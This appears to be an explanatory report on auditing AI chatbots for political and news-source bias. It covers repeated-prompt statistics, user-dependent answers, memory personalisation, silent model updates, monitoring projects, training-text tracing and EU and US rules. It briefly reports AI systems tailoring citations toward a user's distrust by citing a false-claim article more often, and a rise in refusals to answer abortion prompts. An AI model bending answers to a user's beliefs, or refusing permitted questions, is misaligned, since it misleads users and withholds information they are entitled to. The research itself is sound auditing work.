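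In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times, based on their preliminary research. The margin of error is still wide when the answers to a question are evenly split, but it is smaller when they are nearly unanimous or when researchers average over many prompts.

Published tests have often used fewer repeats. Brookings asked each quiz question three times and used the most common answer. If a chatbot gives a certain answer 80% of the time, it will give that answer on all three tries about half the time and look perfectly consistent. Even so, Arya, a chatbot from the conservative social network Gab, gave differing answers to 42.5% of the questions. Brookings acknowledges that keeping only the most common answer hides such inconsistency.

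Repeating one question also says nothing about other questions. Suppose that a chatbot favours each side equally overall, but the rate varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points. The margin for its overall lean is then

margin = 1.96 × √(0.09 / Q + 0.16 / (Q × R))

where Q is the number of questions and R the number of repeats of each. Ten questions asked 40 times each give 400 answers and a margin of 19 points. A hundred questions asked four times each also give 400 answers, but the margin falls to 7 points. For someone who wants to know about a general lean, new questions are worth more than extra repeats.

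### An early case of inconsistent answers

*Stochastic lies* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of this variation on a subject where some answers are plainly false. In October 2023, four people each put the same 28 questions about Russian disinformation to Perplexity, Google Bard (now Gemini) and Bing Chat (now Copilot). They asked in English, at about the same time, from the same university network, and started a new chat for every question. The researchers compared the 336 answers with a baseline that experts on Russian disinformation had agreed on.

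Bard fully matched the baseline in 73% of its answers, Perplexity in 64% and Bing Chat in 56%. These are averages across four people, whose results differed widely. The accuracy ratings differed on 53% of the questions (about 15 of the 28) for one pair of Bing Chat users, but on only 3% (one question) for one pair of Perplexity users. When users asked Bard whether Ukraine had committed genocide in Donbas, one got the answer that it hadn't and another that it was a realistic possibility.

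The 53% figure is for the worst pair, and it includes cases where one answer matched the baseline fully and the other only partly. The researchers also couldn't completely rule out personalisation. Still, a person who asked Bard once about Donbas couldn't know that someone else had just received a different answer.

Newer chatbots may be more consistent. When Vasilyev ran the same prompt twice in a row in 2026, the two scores for an action had opposite signs in less than 1% of cases for the Claude models, 2.3% for Mistral and almost 4% for Gemini. But choosing a number is a simpler task than writing an answer about a war, so the two studies can't show how much consistency has changed.

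### Answers that depend on the user

Many chatbots now store facts about their users and add them to later conversations. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, tested how much a single stored sentence can affect the choice of news sources. Six current models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 midterm elections. For each question, all six received the same ten search results: three from left-leaning outlets, three from centrist ones, three from right-leaning ones and one article containing a false claim or conspiracy theory. Only the stored sentence varied, over 3,000 trials.

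When the chatbot's memory included a sentence saying that the user likes to read a particular outlet, that outlet appeared among the first three citations 33 to 39 percentage points more often. A sentence identifying the user as a Republican shifted the citations to the right by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. The equivalent sentence for a Democrat had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. A sentence about the user's houseplant made no detectable difference, which suggests that the memory's content matters, not just its presence.

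The most worrying result came from a memory that the user distrusts the mainstream media and is developing a theory about the integrity of the election. With this memory, Claude Opus 5.5 cited the article with the false claim in 54% of its answers, up from 24%. The OpenAI models never cited any of these articles. A model may link to an article to correct it, so a citation doesn't show that the model endorses it. The memory combined distrust with an interest in a theory, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

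Hagar ran the models in an open program and placed the memory directly before the question. Commercial chatbots may select and present memories differently. In the Princeton experiment with real ChatGPT accounts, memory had only a small average effect on the slant of the answers.

What users reveal about themselves while discussing one subject can also affect a chatbot's answers on another subject later in the conversation. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested this with a discussion of abortion followed by questions about gun control, and found the effect in Grok but not in any other system in the study.

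Users who check a chatbot in a temporary chat with memory off can compare their results more easily with other people's. But this tests a version of the chatbot that they don't normally see, and the slant may come from the stored memories, so it makes sense to ask the same questions with memory on and off.

### Changes that nobody announces

A chatbot can also change between checks. In the middle of Vasilyev's month of testing, Mistral moved the account to a new version of its service. The visible signs were a renamed button and, a day later, a missing option. But the model's average confidence in its scores fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale, and its scores became milder and 40% closer to those of the other chatbots. Mistral had mentioned the migration in its release notes, which few users are likely to read. The temporary change in Claude Opus 5 had no documented cause.

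Other researchers have found that a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. In the 2024 election study, Cen and colleagues saw both gradual drift and sudden shifts, some of which matched no public announcement, although the changes were often mild.

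Someone who asks about an airstrike in English on Monday and in Turkish a week later may mistake the effect of an update for an effect of language. Asking every version of the question on the same day, in a mixed order, largely avoids this.

### What researchers can do that users can't

Researchers can ask a chatbot to report the same event again with one detail changed, which they can't do with a newspaper. In Hagar's experiment, all six models leaned left in their first three citations, even with no memory and with equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning outlets to choose from. The average lean ranged from −0.10 to −0.36 on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). At −0.36, an answer that cites three sources has roughly one more from the left than from the right. Search rankings can't explain the lean, because all the models received the same results in shuffled order. Differences in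 article quality could explain it, because the experiment balanced the outlets by politics but not by reliability.

Researchers can audit search engines in much the same way. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) describes an audit in which 25 automated users in five countries put neutral queries about the 2024 European elections to four search engines, and researchers put similar queries to language models. They collected 1,455 first pages of search results but only 128 answers from language models. If a view appeared in half of those 128 answers, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points.

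A historian can still read what a newspaper printed about an airstrike in 2014, but nobody can find out what a chatbot would have answered last year to a question that nobody recorded. Grok 3 is no longer available to query, so *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* could compare it with Grok 4.3 only because its author had saved a set of conversations in February 2026.

Metaxa and Engler therefore argue for continuous monitoring instead of one-off audits. Their own project, AI Watchman, asks models about hundreds of social topics every week. In September 2025, while Texas was debating a bill on abortion medication, it recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals to answer prompts about abortion. Refusals returned to normal a week later. Metaxa and Engler do not claim that the debate caused the change, but without the weekly record, nobody outside the company would have known about it.

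The obstacles are mostly financial and legal. Asking five chatbots about 300 topics in ten languages, 20 times each, means collecting 300,000 answers per round. Metaxa and Engler expect some AI companies to threaten researchers with legal action, as some social media companies have done. They want legislators to protect this kind of research.

### MIT's record of election answers

The largest public record of chatbot answers about elections comes from Cen and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). From July to November 2024, they put 573 questions, each in 22 variations, to 12 models almost every day. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* reports a total of more than 16 million responses.

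The researchers separated questions whose answers should stay the same during the campaign from those whose answers could change with events. If answers to the first group change, the model or its settings have probably changed. Without such questions, an auditor can't easily tell whether a different answer comes from a change to the model or from the news. Some variations of the questions added a sentence such as "I am a Democrat". All the models in the initial analysis were sensitive to these statements to some degree, the Gemini models most and the GPT models least.

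For the 2026 midterms, a team led by Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart built a public dashboard, the LLM Election Observatory. The team asks chatbots a fixed set of questions every few days and tracks how the answers vary with the user's location, party and identity (Abazorius, 2026, *Q&A*). It also tracks where the chatbots get their information (MIT News, *What AI chatbots are saying about the midterms*). Another researcher, Hagar, has already taken the five election questions and most of the articles from the observatory's record.

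A fixed list of prompts lets researchers compare answers from different days, but it can't reproduce the way a real user would follow a conversation, and it misses any slant on subjects outside the list. The simulated users are also simpler than real ones. Cen and colleagues accept that people don't usually announce their party the way the 2024 prompts did. A record of answers can't show whether voters noticed a slant or changed their minds.

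### Tracing an answer to its training text

An audit can show that a chatbot's answers are slanted without showing where the slant came from. OLMoTrace, a free tool from the Allen Institute for AI, tries to connect an answer with the training text behind it. It works with the institute's OLMo models, whose training text is public. The tool searches 3.2 billion documents in about four and a half seconds (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025).

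The tool first finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training text. To select the longest and least ordinary stretches, it multiplies the frequencies of the words in each one and keeps those with the smallest results. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by relevance to the whole conversation. The user can read the surrounding passage and, for most web pages, find the original address.

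This comes closer to showing where an answer came from than anything commercial chatbots offer for answers from memory. But Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document should not be treated as the cause of an answer or as a citation for it. A phrase such as "killed five people in the camp" might match a report on a different attack. If a government script appears on thousands of pages, the tool shows only ten, chosen at random, so the user may not realise how common it is.

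Paraphrase is a bigger problem. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. On longer passages, each new name broke up the exact match, and the true source no longer ranked first. News answers are mostly paraphrase, so the tool would presumably miss many of their sources.

When a model's training text is public, researchers can search it for what an answer left out, even if no passage matches the answer. For example, they could count how many documents give each death toll for an airstrike and compare the counts with the model's answers. This would directly test whether the model repeats the most common account. Outsiders can't do this for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because their training text isn't public.

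### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Under the European Commission's template, companies name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the web domains they collected text from, ranked by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer.

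Most large news sites should therefore appear by name, because they publish far more text than an ordinary website. But a company doesn't have to say how much text came from each site or how heavily it weighted that text in training. Under the template, it must say whether it has licensing deals with rights holders, but not with which ones. Readers can use a summary to confirm that a model was trained on a state newspaper, but not to link that newspaper to an answer. They also couldn't tell from the summary that a biotech company's website had repeated a government script.

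The EU's Digital Services Act sets extra rules for search engines and platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Once the European Commission designates them, they must assess risks to elections and public debate, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Google Search has been designated since 2023, and the Commission has used the act to question Google about generative AI in search. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, and at the end of that year the Commission was still assessing whether to designate it. If it is designated, the audits and data access would matter most for checking bias, because they don't depend on what a company chooses to publish.

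Metaxa and Engler also point to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers of the largest models to reduce the risk of harmful manipulation. But signing the code is voluntary, and manipulation is a much narrower idea than media bias.

The main US federal rule on political neutrality in language models concerns what the government buys. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, limits federal agencies to models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and to ask suppliers for documents about their models. The rule doesn't apply to chatbots the public uses, though a company may prefer to train one model for both markets.

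There is a reasonable case for a neutrality rule in purchasing, since taxpayers of every party pay for the software. But Brookings objects that the order counts ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as ideological, which makes its version of neutrality political too. Enforcement is also difficult. Brookings knew of no shared industry test of political bias, and without one an agency has to rely largely on the supplier's own tests. State law adds little so far. A review cited by Metaxa and Engler found proposals on election misinformation from chatbots, but none had become law.

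### Do source labels help?

Labels could save readers the work of looking up each outlet. In May 2026, NewsGuard announced a paid browser extension meant to provide them in ChatGPT and Gemini. Readers need such labels because the chatbots in NewsGuard's own test almost never identified partisan sites themselves. But the extension reaches only people who pay for it, who are probably more careful about sources than most.

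New sites are another difficulty. According to Novaknown, the Alaska Independent registered its website on 30 May 2026, less than four months before NewsGuard published its test. A rating company has to find and assess such a site before the election it was built for.

The best evidence on NewsGuard's labels predates their use in chatbots. In a randomised experiment, published in 2022 as *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality and fail to reduce misperceptions*, Aslett and colleagues tested a browser extension that shows the labels in social media feeds and search results. They surveyed more than 3,000 Americans and tracked the browsing of almost a thousand. After three weeks, the labels had made no detectable difference, on average, to how much low-quality news people read or to their belief in popular false claims. The study found only suggestive evidence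 that the labels improved the news diets of the heaviest readers of unreliable sites.

Labels might work better in a chatbot, where readers see few other clues about a source, or they might work worse, because someone who has already read the answer has less reason to look at the links. Finding out would take a new experiment.

Some proposals would label the answer instead of the outlet. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, suggested in January 2026 that AI news answers carry a standard "nutrition label" showing what kinds of sources went into them. Stanford researchers cited by Brookings have suggested that companies mark biased answers as non-neutral. To do this, a company would need a reliable way to detect the bias, and it could use the same method to correct the answer.

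A nutrition label would have the same main weakness as source links, because it describes only what went into the answer. Readers would learn more from a list of the pages that the chatbot retrieved but didn't use. For the favourable answer about the rent cap, that list might include the landlords' association's page, with its headline about cancelled building projects.
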